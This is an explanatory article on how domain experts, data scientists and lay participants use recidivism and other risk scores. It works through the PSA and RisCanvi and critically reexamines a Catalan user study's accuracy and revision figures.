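# How domain experts, data scientists and lay people differ in using risk prediction tools

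## What does it mean to compare users of a risk score?

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to have a given outcome, such as a new arrest, a complication after surgery or a missed loan payment. A statistical model or a checklist produces it. Courts, prisons, child welfare agencies, hospitals and lenders use such scores, but a human usually makes the final decision. Research on how well people use them covers three groups. Domain experts, such as judges, prison psychologists, caseworkers and doctors, have trained or work in the field the score applies to. Data scientists have training in statistics or machine learning but no special knowledge of that field. Lay participants have neither kind of training, and researchers usually recruit them through online platforms.

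Agencies keep a human in charge partly so that someone can correct the tool when it is wrong. Finding out which background helps a person do that is difficult because "expert" and "using a score well" can each mean several things.

### How a score is made

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a short checklist that many American courts consult when deciding whether to release someone before trial. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from the organisation that supports the tool, gives the full points tables. The PSA uses nine facts about a person's age, current charge and record to calculate three scores: one for missing a court hearing, one for a new arrest and one for a new arrest for violence. The score for missing a hearing uses four of these facts. A charge already pending at the time of the arrest adds 1 point, and so does any earlier conviction.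 One missed hearing in the past two years adds 2 points; two or more add 4. An older missed hearing adds 1. The total runs from 0 to 7, and a table converts it to a scale from 1 to 6. Somebody with a pending charge, an earlier conviction and one recent missed hearing has 4 points, which convert to a score of 4. A second recent missed hearing would raise the total to 6 and the score to 5.

A logistic regression is a formula that statisticians fit to past cases. It adds up a coefficient for each fact to get a total z, and the probability of the outcome is 1 / (1 + e^−z). For example, an invented model might start from −2, add 0.7 for a pending charge and add 0.4 for each earlier conviction. For a person with a pending charge and two convictions, z = −2 + 0.7 + 0.8 = −0.5, which gives a probability of about 38%. A PSA score of 4, by contrast, is a position on a scale, and a reader needs further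 data to know how often people with that score miss court.

The two kinds of score are closely related. *Man and Machine*, a review of risk scoring in criminal courts (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), reports that the PSA's weights appear to come from a logistic regression whose odds ratios the developers rounded to whole numbers. In the invented model, a pending charge multiplies the odds by e^0.7, or about 2, so it would become 2 points. Most criminal justice tools now in use are of this classical kind. The only deployed exception Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify is a machine-learning system at Pennsylvania's parole board. Another example, from prisons in England and Wales, is a tool for predicting violence in custody. *Violence in Prisons Estimator*, an account of the tool by His Majesty's Prison and Probation Service, names an Explainable Boosting Machine as the chosen method.

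### Who sees the result

Often one person fills in the form and another makes the decision. With the PSA, staff look up the nine facts in court and police databases, and software adds the points. The organisation's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbid scoring by hand. The report must show all nine answers as well as the three scores. According to the same organisation's *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness*, the report goes to the judge and, in most places, to the prosecutor and the defence lawyer. The judge can still make any decision the law allows. A decision that departs from what the score or its attached rule recommends is called an override.

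Probation staff in England and Wales see less detail than a judge with a PSA report, who can check each of the nine answers against the file. *Revalidation* (Craik, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Ministry of Justice check of the national tools, describes a score for serious reoffending that is the sum of three estimates: one for serious non-sexual violence, one for contact sexual offences and one for offences involving indecent images of children. Practitioners see only the total and a risk level for each of the two sexual components, so they have less to check than the judge, whatever their training.

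### What "expert" covers

A person can have knowledge of the field, statistical training or practice with the particular tool without having the others.

Knowledge of the field can help a user interpret the facts of a case. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate recorded facts, which both the model and the human can use, from facts that only the human sees, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo. This private information may improve a prediction. But a judge also notices a defendant's demeanour, which may carry little information, and fatigue can affect how she interprets it. Someone who knows the field ought to be better at telling useful cues from noise, but this has to be tested.

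Statistical training helps users interpret the number itself. It teaches them to consider how common the outcome is overall, and to read a prediction of 30% as meaning that about 30 of every 100 people with that prediction should have the outcome.

People learn a tool's rules by practising with it, not from a degree in criminology or statistics. Under the *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), also from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, two violent charges in one court case count as two prior violent convictions, while a missed hearing counts once per case, however many charges the case involved. Some rules can lower a person's score even though his record has not improved. Suppose police arrest a thirty-year-old for a violent offence, and he has one earlier conviction, also for violence. He gets 2 points for the current offence, 1 for having a conviction and 1 for its being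 violent. Four points are enough to raise the PSA's "violence flag". The court releases him, he misses a hearing, and prosecutors charge him with failure to appear as a new crime. That non-violent charge is now his current offence, and the violent one becomes a pending charge worth 1 point. His total falls to 3, and the flag is removed. The manual does require staff to tell the judge about the underlying violent charge, but someone new to the tool, however well educated, would have little reason to look for it.

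Most studies cannot separate the effects of field knowledge, experience with the tool and statistical training, because the groups they compare differ in several of these at once. A probation officer knows the field, has often used the tool for years and may have had some statistical training. An online participant has none of that, and also differs from the officer in age, schooling, pay and how much is at stake in the answer. If the officer predicts better, the study cannot show which difference is responsible. The three factors, each present or absent, make eight combinations, but some are very rare. For example, few data scientists have spent years scoring prisoners.

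Recruitment makes these groups even harder to compare. *Comparing Clinical Judgment with MySurgeryRisk Algorithm for Preoperative Risk Assessment* (2018), a pilot study of surgical risk, had 20 physicians, so dividing them by both statistical training and experience with the tool would leave about five in each group. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that laboratory comparisons of humans with criminal justice scores have mostly used lay participants. A Catalan experiment comes closer to a full comparison because it gave domain experts, data scientists and lay people the same cases, though some of the domain experts already used a version of the tool at work.

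### The two-step experiment

The usual experiment comes from older research on how people take advice from one another. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the judge-advisor framework, in which a "judge" (anyone who has to make a judgement) receives advice from an "advisor" and must decide what to do with it. Studies with an algorithm as the advisor became more common around 2020. In the sequence that *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes, the participant makes an initial prediction, sees the advice and then gives a final answer.

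In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (2022), participants read a short description of a defendant and estimated the chance of a rearrest within three years of release, using a slider from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. They then saw the algorithm's recommendation and could change their answers. In the surgical pilot, physicians likewise rated the risk of each complication from 0 to 100 before and after they worked with the algorithm.

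Participants need to make an initial prediction before they see the score so that its influence can be measured. If a participant sees the score straight away and answers 40%, nobody can tell whether the score changed her prediction or whether she would have said 40% anyway. The initial prediction makes the design somewhat less realistic, since a judge who opens a PSA report has no separate step for recording her own estimate.

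The type of answer participants give also matters. The advice and the prediction have to be on the same scale. In a pre-study for *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), ten students never changed a yes-or-no decision when the advice agreed with it, so the researchers showed advice only when it disagreed. On a percentage scale, exact agreement is rarer, and participants can move part of the way toward the advice, which a yes-or-no answer can't show.

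### Measuring how good a prediction is

Researchers prefer the AUC (area under the curve) to the share of correct predictions, which can mislead badly. A model that never predicts reoffending is useless, but if fewer than 5% of a group reoffend, it is right more than 95% of the time. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome was rated riskier than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

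With a handful of cases one can compute it by hand. Suppose somebody predicts the risk for five people. The two who went on to reoffend had predictions of 70% and 40%. The three who did not had 50%, 30% and 10%. Each reoffender makes a pair with each non-reoffender, which gives six pairs:

| | Did not reoffend, 50% | Did not reoffend, 30% | Did not reoffend, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, 70% | right order | right order | right order |
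| Reoffended, 40% | wrong order | right order | right order |

Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. (A tie counts as half.) If the 40% had been 55%, the AUC would have been 1. One changed answer can move the AUC a long way when there are few cases, as in experiments where each participant judges only a dozen people. For comparison, a systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA.

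AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving all five numbers in the example leaves it at 5/6. Halving does change calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the outcome occurs. The original predictions average 40%, which matches the two in five people who reoffended. The halved predictions average 20%, which is far too low. A full check of calibration would also test whether the outcome occurred in about 10% of the cases rated 10%, about 30% of those rated 30%, and so on, which requires many more than five cases.

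In practice, a score can rank people well and still be poorly calibrated. Craik and colleagues compared predictions with two years of proven reoffending and found that the score for offences involving indecent images ranked men very well, with a C-index of 0.857. The C-index is a relative of the AUC that also takes account of who reoffended sooner. In the score's high-risk band, however, the actual rate was 9.66 percentage points above the predicted one. A probation officer could rely on that score to decide whom to see first and still badly underestimate the chance of a new offence. Similarly, a caseworker may rank her own cases very well but give them probabilities that are much too high.

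### Measuring how far a person moves

Weight on advice is the share of the distance between the initial prediction and the score that a person covers when revising:

weight on advice = (revised − initial) / (score − initial)

If a participant first estimates a risk of 20%, sees a score of 40% and revises her estimate to 30%, the weight she gave the score is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she kept her first estimate, and 1 means that she adopted the score.

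The ratio is unstable when the initial prediction is close to the score. Someone who starts at 38%, sees a score of 40% and ends at 43% has a weight of 2.5, and if the initial prediction equals the score, the formula divides by zero. Researchers have to choose how to handle such cases. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), which reports a forecasting experiment, not a risk-scoring one, left out cases with a gap below five units and clipped every ratio to the range from 0 to 1. By that method, the weight on advice from a "personal AI" was 0.41, while a weight fitted to the pooled data from the rounds with a single adviser was 0.55. Such differences in method are enough to make it risky to compare the weights of two groups from different studies.

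Coarse answer scales also make it hard to measure how far a user moves toward a score. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) had participants judge 50 defendants in steps of 10 percentage points and rounded the algorithm's predictions to match. A participant at 30% who saw a score of 40% could keep her answer or adopt the score, but she couldn't choose a value in between.

### Too much reliance and too little

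Weight on advice measures how far users move their estimates toward the score, and a large shift is good only if the score is accurate enough to justify it. Researchers often describe two kinds of misuse. Automation bias is following a tool's output when the available evidence shows it is wrong, and algorithm aversion is rejecting a tool's output even though it is more accurate than the alternative.

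The same weight on advice can reflect either algorithm aversion or automation bias. The participant who moved from 20% to 30% after seeing a score of 40% has a weight of 0.5, whether or not the score is sound. If it is sound, and about 40% of people like this defendant reoffend, her initial prediction was 20 points too low and she made only half of the correction. This is partial algorithm aversion. But if the score rests on a conviction that the file plainly shows was overturned on appeal, and would be 20% without it, her initial prediction was right. She then moved 10 points away from it because of a mistake she could have spotted, which is partial automation bias.

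Agreement with the tool is weak evidence for the same reason. A person who accepts every output of an accurate system will score well, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) classes this as compliance because she has not told good advice from bad. Researchers want to see people rely on advice that helps and set aside advice that does not, and a study needs cases of both kinds to detect this. It also needs many cases, because a single outcome rarely shows whether the person's judgment or the score was more accurate. For example, people with a true risk of 20% will still reoffend one time in five. How much weight the advice deserves on average depends on the accuracy of both the person and the score.

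### Predicting and deciding

All of these measures concern predictions, while a judge or caseworker has to decide what to do. Two judges may agree that a defendant has a 35% chance of a new arrest but disagree about whether that risk justifies detention, so one may release him while the other does not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the choice of such a threshold as a question of values that data cannot settle. At sentencing, judges also weigh retribution and deterrence. The PSA formally separates prediction from decision. *How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, describes the Release Conditions Matrix, which matches scores to conditions of release. Each local system writes its own matrix, so the same score can lead to different suggestions in two counties.

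Payments in an experiment can change participants' answers without changing their estimates of risk. In one version of the rearrest experiment in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, participants earned $0.27 for each correct yes-or-no prediction. In another, they earned $0.36 for correctly predicting a rearrest and $0.18 for correctly predicting none. Wrong answers earned nothing in either version. With equal payments, participants can expect to earn more by answering "yes" only when the chance of rearrest, p, is above one half. With the unequal payments, they can expect to earn more by answering "yes" when 0.36p is greater than 0.18(1 − p), which means p is above one third. A participant who puts the risk at 40% should therefore answer "no" in the first version and "yes" in the second.

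Outside the laboratory, researchers usually cannot observe what a user of a risk score predicts. They can see whom a judge detained, but they learn what happened only with the people she released. A judge who overrides a score may think the prediction is wrong, or she may accept it and still decide that the risk does not justify detention.

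## What happened when all three groups judged the same cases?

In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (2024), Portela, Castillo and colleagues gave domain experts, data scientists and lay participants the same descriptions of released prisoners. All participants estimated how likely each person was to return to prison within two years, and most then saw a risk score and could change their answers. The domain experts and data scientists mostly ranked the cases somewhat better than the lay participants did. Domain experts changed their answers in 37% of cases, lay participants in 26% and data scientists in 13%. Nearly every group did better after seeing the score. But the expert groups were small, only three of the eleven people they judged had reoffended, and several of the paper's conclusions do not match its tables.

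### The prison tool behind the study

Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi since 2010. Staff use each inmate's record and interviews to code 43 items covering his criminal history, family, health, attitudes and personality. An algorithm estimates risk from these items, and a team of professionals uses both the items and the estimates to make a decision. They usually repeat the assessment every six months. Portela and colleagues list four outcomes that RisCanvi predicts: a further violent offence, violence inside prison, self-injury and breaking a prison permit. The Catalan government's own audit, *Auditoria de l'algorisme RisCanvi* (Departament de Justícia, Drets i Memòria, 2024), covers five, because it includes general as well as violent reoffending.

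Catalan law requires a risk assessment before anyone's final release, according to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026). The paper traces RisCanvi to criminology's risk-need-responsivity model. Under this model, staff should match the intensity of rehabilitation to a person's risk, work on the needs that contribute to his offending and adapt the treatment to him. A prison psychologist therefore has reason to care about what could change in a person, as well as his current risk.

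AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* explains that a shorter screening version exists because the full assessment takes a lot of work. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time.

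For violent reoffending, the official formula uses 23 of the 43 items. A group of experts chose a whole-number weight for each, from −3 to 3. Portela and colleagues replaced this formula with a logistic regression that used the same 23 items plus age, gender and nationality. They fitted it to 597 cases of prisoners released between 2010 and 2013. The regression had an AUC of 0.76, against 0.72 for the official formula. More complex methods did no better on so few cases, with an AUC of 0.73 for a random forest and 0.69 for a neural network. The prison administration had also considered machine learning but rejected it, according to AlgorithmWatch, because a cost-benefit analysis showed no significant improvement.

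Some facts raise the risk score in the official formula but lower it in the regression. If the offence that put someone in prison was violent, the official formula adds 3 points. In the regression, the coefficient for the same item is −0.74, so a violent offence lowers the predicted risk if all other answers stay the same. Alcohol abuse also has an official weight of 3, but its regression coefficient is −0.89. With 597 cases and many overlapping items, the negative coefficients may be largely due to chance. But a professional who knew the official tool might well have expected a high score where the study's model gave a lower one. Some domain experts believed they were using the official algorithm, despite being told otherwise in the introduction.

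### The eleven cases and the people who judged them

The researchers followed their ethics board's advice not to show participants any real prisoner's data. They mixed the answers of prisoners with similar risk levels to make 90 "semi-synthetic" cases, and tested these on 31 lay participants to learn which ones people found difficult. They then chose eight non-reoffenders and three reoffenders, so that the eleven cases included some that were easy or hard for people and some that were easy or hard for the model.

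Participants first practised on three other cases and learned the true outcome after each, but they got no such feedback on the eleven test cases. For each test case, they read the 23 items, made an initial prediction, picked the three items that mattered most to them and rated their confidence. Members of the control groups then went on to the next case. Everyone else saw the score beside their own prediction, which they could then revise.

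Most participants used one of two scales. The absolute scale gave a probability from 0% to 100%. The relative scale gave a score from 0 to 10 for how a person compared with other prisoners. Both scales also had five named risk levels.

The 541 lay participants lived in Catalonia and joined through Prolific, an online platform, in rounds of 247, 146 and 148 people. The other 68 participants, here called specialists, came from universities, professional groups on social media and the Catalan Justice Department. They included 25 data scientists (14 students and 11 professionals) and 29 domain experts (4 master's students in criminology and 25 professionals). The remaining 14 were professionals from the Justice Department who took part later.

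These 14 professionals and the lay participants in the third round were asked to estimate the chance of imprisonment for a new violent crime, which is closer to what the model predicts. Earlier participants had estimated the chance of an arrest for a new crime. Arrests for any crime are more common than imprisonment for a violent one, so earlier participants who took the question literally should have given higher numbers than the model's score.

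It is hard to establish how accurate the score was on these particular cases. In the first lay round, the model's AUC on the chosen cases was only 0.61. The researchers then swapped two cases, which raised it to 0.75, close to its performance on the full data. However, their table of the model's right and wrong answers adds up to twelve cases instead of eleven. It also shows the model flagging one of the three reoffenders and six of the nine non-reoffenders, which is incompatible with an AUC of 0.75. The flagged reoffender could outrank at most all nine non-reoffenders, and the other two could each outrank only the three who were not flagged. That makes at most 15 of 27 pairs, or an AUC of 0.56. The table must therefore contain another mistake (swapping its columns would remove the conflict), and readers cannot tell from it how often participants saw a misleading score.

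### Initial predictions

Portela and colleagues report that the specialists' initial predictions had an AUC 0.02 to 0.09 higher than any lay group's. Their appendix gives separate averages for each background and scale. The table below leaves out the first lay round because its participants judged a different set of cases. The numbers in brackets are each group's total membership across both scales.

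| Group | Absolute scale, initial → revised AUC | Relative scale, initial → revised AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Lay participants, second round (129) | 0.582 → 0.665 | 0.606 → 0.622 |
| Lay participants, third round (131) | 0.590 → 0.669 | 0.636 → 0.655 |
| Data science students (14) | 0.652 → 0.690 | 0.589 → 0.667 |
| Data science professionals (11) | 0.736 → 0.729 | 0.667 → 0.719 |
| Criminology students (4) | 0.771 → 0.833 | 0.750 → 0.729 |
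| Justice Department professionals (25) | 0.636 → 0.773 | 0.637 → 0.673 |
| Later Justice Department professionals (14) | 0.549 → 0.701 | 0.562 → 0.594 |

With three reoffenders and eight non-reoffenders, each participant's AUC is calculated from 24 pairs. Ordering one more pair correctly raises it by about 0.04, so the reported lead is between half a pair and two pairs per person. Averaging over many participants reduces the effect of individual differences but not the effect of which cases were chosen, because everyone judged the same three reoffenders. Swapping two cases changed the model's own AUC by 0.14, more than the largest lead. With three different reoffenders, the groups might have ranked in a different order.

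The specialists' lead also depends on which lay participants they are compared with. In the second and third rounds, the 17 lay participants in each control group, who never saw a score, had an AUC of 0.65. Those who were about to see one had initial AUCs between 0.58 and 0.64. The researchers suggest that people may have put less effort into an initial prediction when they expected help and a second chance. The 25 Justice Department professionals had no lead over the control groups. *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, lists every difference between groups that passes a loose test of significance (p < 0.1), and the difference between the initial predictions of the specialists and the second-round control group is not among them.

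The specialists may also have saved effort, in which case they are better at the task than their initial predictions suggest. A control group of specialists who did not see the score could have shown whether they did, but every specialist in the study saw it.

The specialists also differed a lot among themselves. The paper describes data scientists and domain experts as having similar initial AUCs, but on the absolute scale the data science professionals reached 0.74 and the Justice Department professionals 0.64, a gap larger than the reported lead over lay participants. Among students, the criminologists did better than the data scientists, but there were only four criminologists, split between two scales.

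The 14 later professionals had the most experience with risk tools, averaging 5.0 on a five-point scale in the absolute-scale group and 4.5 in the relative-scale group, against just over 3 for the earlier specialists. Yet their initial AUCs of 0.55 and 0.56 were lower than those of the lay participants who used the same scales. Portela and colleagues attribute this to noise, which is reasonable for groups of six and eight people. The data science professionals' high AUC deserves the same caution, because there were only 11 of them, divided between two scales. All 68 specialists together had an initial AUC of 0.64, slightly below that of the lay control groups.

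The researchers calculated that they needed 88 people in each group to reliably detect a medium-sized difference. The domain experts may also have had less experience than readers would expect of professionals. About 16 of the original 29 were 25 or younger, and only four were students, so around half of the 25 professionals were 25 or younger.

Other features of the design probably helped the lay groups, which is a reason not to dismiss the specialists' lead completely. Lay participants could earn a £1 bonus for an AUC above 0.7. The researchers also removed 137 people from the second round, almost as many as the 146 they kept, because they left cases unfinished or took less than five minutes or more than an hour. Portela and colleagues conclude that lay participants are not comparable to professionals in tests of risk tools. That may well be true, but the initial predictions only weakly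 support it.

### After the score

The groups differed more clearly after participants saw the score and revised their predictions. On the absolute scale, the 2022 version by Portela and colleagues reports a p-value of 0.02 for the difference between specialists and second-round lay participants at this stage. Much of this difference came from the Justice Department professionals, whose AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.77, or by about three pairs out of 24. The data science students gained one pair, and the data science professionals, who had started high, gained none.

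Anyone who copied the model would have had an AUC of 0.75. Only the four criminology students and the Justice Department professionals who used the absolute scale finished above that. The professionals' lead was about half of one of the case pairs that AUC compares, which is too little to show that their knowledge added anything to the score. Professionals from the same department who used the relative scale improved by only 0.04 and finished at 0.67. Background therefore cannot explain all of the absolute-scale group's gain, although the subgroups are too small to say how much of the difference was due to the scale.

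The appendix also contains Brier scores, which assess the predicted probabilities themselves and not only how they rank people. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for reoffending, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. Three of the eleven people reoffended, so answering 27% every time would score 3/11 × 8/11, or 0.198. On the absolute scale, every group's initial predictions were worse than that. The Justice Department professionals scored 0.236, the data science professionals 0.219 and the second-round lay participants 0.265. After revision, the Justice Department professionals improved to 0.191 and the criminology students to 0.169, but all the other groups still did worse than the constant answer.

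Since most groups ranked the cases better than chance, the problem must lie largely in the probabilities they chose. The wording of the question may have contributed by leading participants to estimate the probability of a more common event. But it is probably not the whole explanation, because the lay participants who answered the corrected question had an almost identical initial Brier score of 0.263.

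A further table shows how the choice of measure can make a result look better than it is. To convert predictions into yes-or-no answers, the researchers picked the cut-off with the best F1 score, which combines the share of flagged people who reoffended with the share of reoffenders who were flagged. For the Justice Department professionals on the absolute scale, F1 rose from 0.58 for their initial predictions to 0.59 for their revised ones. But the cut-off for the initial predictions flagged 74% of reoffenders and 51% of non-reoffenders, while the cut-off for the revised predictions flagged only 18% of reoffenders and 22% of non-reoffenders. The researchers used a weighted F1, which gives more importance to the more common outcome. Eight of the eleven people did not reoffend, so answering "no" can raise the score.

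### How often people revised

A typical domain expert changed about four of her eleven predictions (37%), while lay participants changed about three and data scientists one or two. These rates already appear in the 2022 version of the paper, which predates the third lay round and the addition of 14 professionals, so they describe only the earlier participants.

The paper also gives an overall revision rate of 20%, which is inconsistent with its rates for the three groups. Weighted by group size, the 29 domain experts and 25 data scientists have a combined rate of 26%, the same as the lay participants. The overall rate should therefore be about 26%, however many lay participants it includes. Portela and colleagues do not explain the difference.

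Even if the group rates are correct, they do not show who relied more on the score. Two participants could both start 20 points away from the score in all eleven cases. If one changes four predictions by 5 points each, she moves 20 points in total. If the other changes only two predictions but adopts the score both times, she moves 40 points, so the score influences her twice as much even though she revises half as often. Weight on advice would measure this difference, because it is the share of the distance between the initial prediction and the score that a person moves, but the paper does not report it for any group.

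People also have more reason to revise when their initial estimate is far from the score. In the paper's 2022 version, specialists started about as far from the score as lay participants, but in the 2024 version, which includes the 14 later professionals, they started further away. Neither version gives separate starting distances for domain experts and data scientists. If data scientists started closer to the score, they could have revised less often while trusting it just as much.

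Three data scientists, four criminology students and six Justice Department staff, most of them psychologists, joined focus groups after the experiment. The data scientists said that when the score was far from their own estimate, they moved halfway towards it, a weight on advice of 0.5. Domain experts said they sometimes did the same, but kept their initial prediction when they felt confident in it. Many participants admitted to rushing through the early cases and slowing down when the score contradicted them. If the three data scientists were typical, their group changed its predictions rarely but by fairly large amounts. Three people's recollections cannot establish that, but the researchers could have calculated the size of the changes from the recorded answers.

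As the experiment went on, participants' initial predictions moved closer to the model's. By the tenth case, a participant had already seen nine of the model's scores, so their initial prediction was no longer independent of the tool. How much people changed their answers depended more on how many cases they had already judged than on whether the score was too high, too low or about right. Confidence stayed near 3.5 out of 5 among the data scientists and the original domain experts. It stayed between 3.7 and 3.9 among lay participants in the second and third rounds, even though their AUCs were lower.

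### What each group looked at

All three groups chose their most important items from much the same list. The data scientists and domain experts even had the same top five, in a different order:

| Rank | Lay participants | Data scientists | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | History of violence | Increasing frequency, severity and diversity of crimes | Pro-criminal or antisocial attitudes |
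| 2 | Violent current offence | History of violence | Increasing frequency, severity and diversity of crimes |
| 3 | Increasing frequency, severity and diversity of crimes | Lack of viable plans | Limited response to treatment |
| 4 | Lack of viable plans | Limited response to treatment | Lack of viable plans |
| 5 | Pro-criminal or antisocial attitudes | Pro-criminal or antisocial attitudes | History of violence |

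Domain experts focused more on dynamic factors, which can change, such as a prisoner's response to psychological treatment. Lay participants and data scientists referred more often to static factors, such as a history of violence. This fits the domain experts' work, since a psychologist can try to change a prisoner's attitudes but not his history of violence.

Focusing on treatable factors does not necessarily improve predictions. In the study's regression, a history of violence has a coefficient of 0.75, compared with 0.52 for limited response to treatment, 0.47 for pro-criminal attitudes and 0.42 for lack of plans, yet the domain experts ranked it fifth. All groups put increasing criminality in their top three, although its coefficient is slightly negative (−0.25). The lay participants' second choice, a violent current offence, has a coefficient of −0.74. If the regression is right, lay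 participants often cited a fact that should have lowered their estimates. But the dataset behind these coefficients is too small to justify calling anyone's choices errors.

### Numeracy and the meaning of "high"

The researchers measured numeracy, the ability to work with probabilities and percentages, with three short questions, such as how many times a fair die would show an even number in 1,000 rolls. Among data scientists, 96% answered at least two correctly, compared with 59% of the original 29 domain experts and between 61% and 74% of lay participants, depending on the round. By this measure, the domain experts were no more numerate than the lay participants, and 17% of the experts got every question wrong.

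In discussing their study's limitations, Portela and colleagues describe the criminologists as highly numerate, like the data scientists, but their own table contradicts this. They found no correlation between numeracy and predictive accuracy, but a numeracy test with four possible scores and an AUC based on 24 pairs are both crude measures, so they could easily have missed a modest relationship.

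In the focus groups, domain experts and data scientists differed in what they considered a high risk, which a numeracy test would not detect. Domain experts regarded a risk of reoffending above 30% as high and a reason for concern. They thought a risk above 50% would be difficult, though not impossible, to reduce through treatment. Some data scientists did not consider even 50% high. One data scientist said they set the ends of the scale by imagining a first-time thief at the bottom and a killer at the top. The domain experts doubted that very low risks were realistic, because almost anyone might commit a crime at some point.

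These differences matter because the same 40% score could lead a psychologist to plan intensive treatment but not alarm a data scientist. The domain experts also saw risk as something to reduce, for example from 37% to 20%, and not only as something to predict.

The paper is unclear about which scale participants preferred. Its focus group results report that participants generally preferred the relative scale, with scores such as 3.7 out of 10, to a percentage. But its discussion cites the same focus groups as confirming that professionals preferred the absolute scale because it was closer to their work. Professionals may have differed from the other participants, but the paper does not report this.

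### How much automation people wanted

Before and after the eleven cases, participants chose how much of the decision to give to a computer. At level 1 the expert decides alone. At level 2 the computer suggests several options and the expert sets the risk level. At level 3 the computer suggests one option, and the expert can provide another. At level 5 the computer decides alone. Among domain experts, 48% chose level 3 and 38% chose level 2. Among data scientists, 32% chose level 3 and 36% chose level 2, and their answers were more spread out, from level 1 to level 4. In the focus groups, one data scientist imagined an algorithm that could eventually decide almost on its own, while another doubted that anyone could eliminate its errors.

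Portela and colleagues conclude that participants wanted less automation after working with the score, perhaps because disagreeing with it had made them see the need for human oversight. The averages offer little support for this. Among the original specialists, the preferred level fell only slightly on a five-point scale, from 2.75 to 2.68 on the absolute scale and from 3.11 to 3.05 on the relative scale. Second-round lay participants showed larger falls, from 2.61 to 2.48 and from 3.00 to 2.60, but their control group's average also fell, from 2.82 to 2.59, although nobody in it saw a score.

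The 14 later professionals, who had the most experience of risk tools, moved in the opposite direction and wanted more automation after the experiment than before it. Their average preferred level rose from 3.00 to 3.33 on the absolute scale and from 3.00 to 3.50 on the relative one, but in such a small group a few changed answers could produce this result. The paper doesn't give separate before-and-after averages for data scientists and the original domain experts, so readers can't tell whether their views diverged.

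### Professionals who adjust the items

In the experiment, all participants received the 23 items already filled in. The data scientists generally accepted the answers, but the Justice Department staff in the focus groups did not. They objected that "yes", "maybe" and "no" could not describe a prisoner accurately, and they missed being able to explore or negotiate the answers. They said that at work they sometimes offset a high value on one item with a lower value on another so that the final score matched the risk they considered appropriate. One participant said that some colleagues code more punitively and others more protectively. Most of the professionals wanted teams to review one another's codings.

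Suppose a psychologist expects a prisoner's score to come out too high. She could code him as accurately as possible and then override the result, which would leave a record of her disagreement. If she instead changes his hostility from "yes" to "maybe", the score may fall to the level she thinks is right, and a count of overrides will miss the correction. The adjustment could improve the prediction if she knows something about the prisoner that the items don't capture, or make it worse if she is just more lenient than her colleagues.

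The psychologists also worried that judges might set aside a professional's report in favour of the score, which would give a psychologist another reason to make the score fit her report. The six staff members in these focus groups are too few to show how common such adjustments are, but even occasional ones make it harder to compare human and tool, because the official score then contains some of the professional's own judgment. The study's regression may contain it too, because the researchers fitted it to items that prison staff had coded.

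This difficulty remains even when auditors check the algorithm's error rates. The Departament de Justícia's summary of its 2024 audit reports no serious discrimination by sex, age or nationality in the full version of RisCanvi, although errors were somewhat more common for people under 30 on three of the five outcomes. The screening version more often missed self-harm among women, foreigners and people under 30. The auditors reviewed only the algorithm's results for this analysis, not the procedure staff follow after receiving them. If a psychologist lowers the rating on an item and the prisoner later commits a violent offence, such an analysis counts the missed prediction as the algorithm's error.

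## Do experts predict better than lay people before they see a score?

There is little direct evidence that experts predict better than lay people before they see a score. In the Catalan experiment, the specialists predicted at most slightly better than the lay participants. Most other researchers have compared only one of the two groups with a formula. Formulas usually predict at least as well as experts, and lay people can predict almost as well as a formula when they receive a short list of the right facts. Experts are most likely to beat a formula when they know relevant facts that are not in it. Emergency doctors seem to use such facts, but experts also respond to irrelevant details, which make their predictions worse.

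### Experts against formulas

The debate goes back at least to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which a professional weighs the facts in her head, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule combines them. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) notes that even very simple rules often did better than experts. Meehl later said that no other controversy in social science had produced so many varied studies with such uniform results.

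However, the average advantage of the rules is modest. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (Tan, Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) summarises a meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues (2000) of 136 studies on human health and behaviour. Statistical predictions were about 10% more accurate than human ones on average, though some studies found no difference and in a few the humans did better. Only three of the recidivism studies recorded accuracy, and in all three human and statistical predictions were about equally accurate.

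*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) reports that a later meta-analysis of 41 studies (Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 2006) more strongly favoured formulas for predicting violence and other crime. It also cites several studies in which risk tools predicted reoffending better than judges and correctional officers did. Together, these findings outweigh the three recidivism studies in the older meta-analysis. But an expert who predicts slightly worse than a formula could still predict much better than an untrained person, or no better at all, and these comparisons can't show which.

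### Lay people against COMPAS

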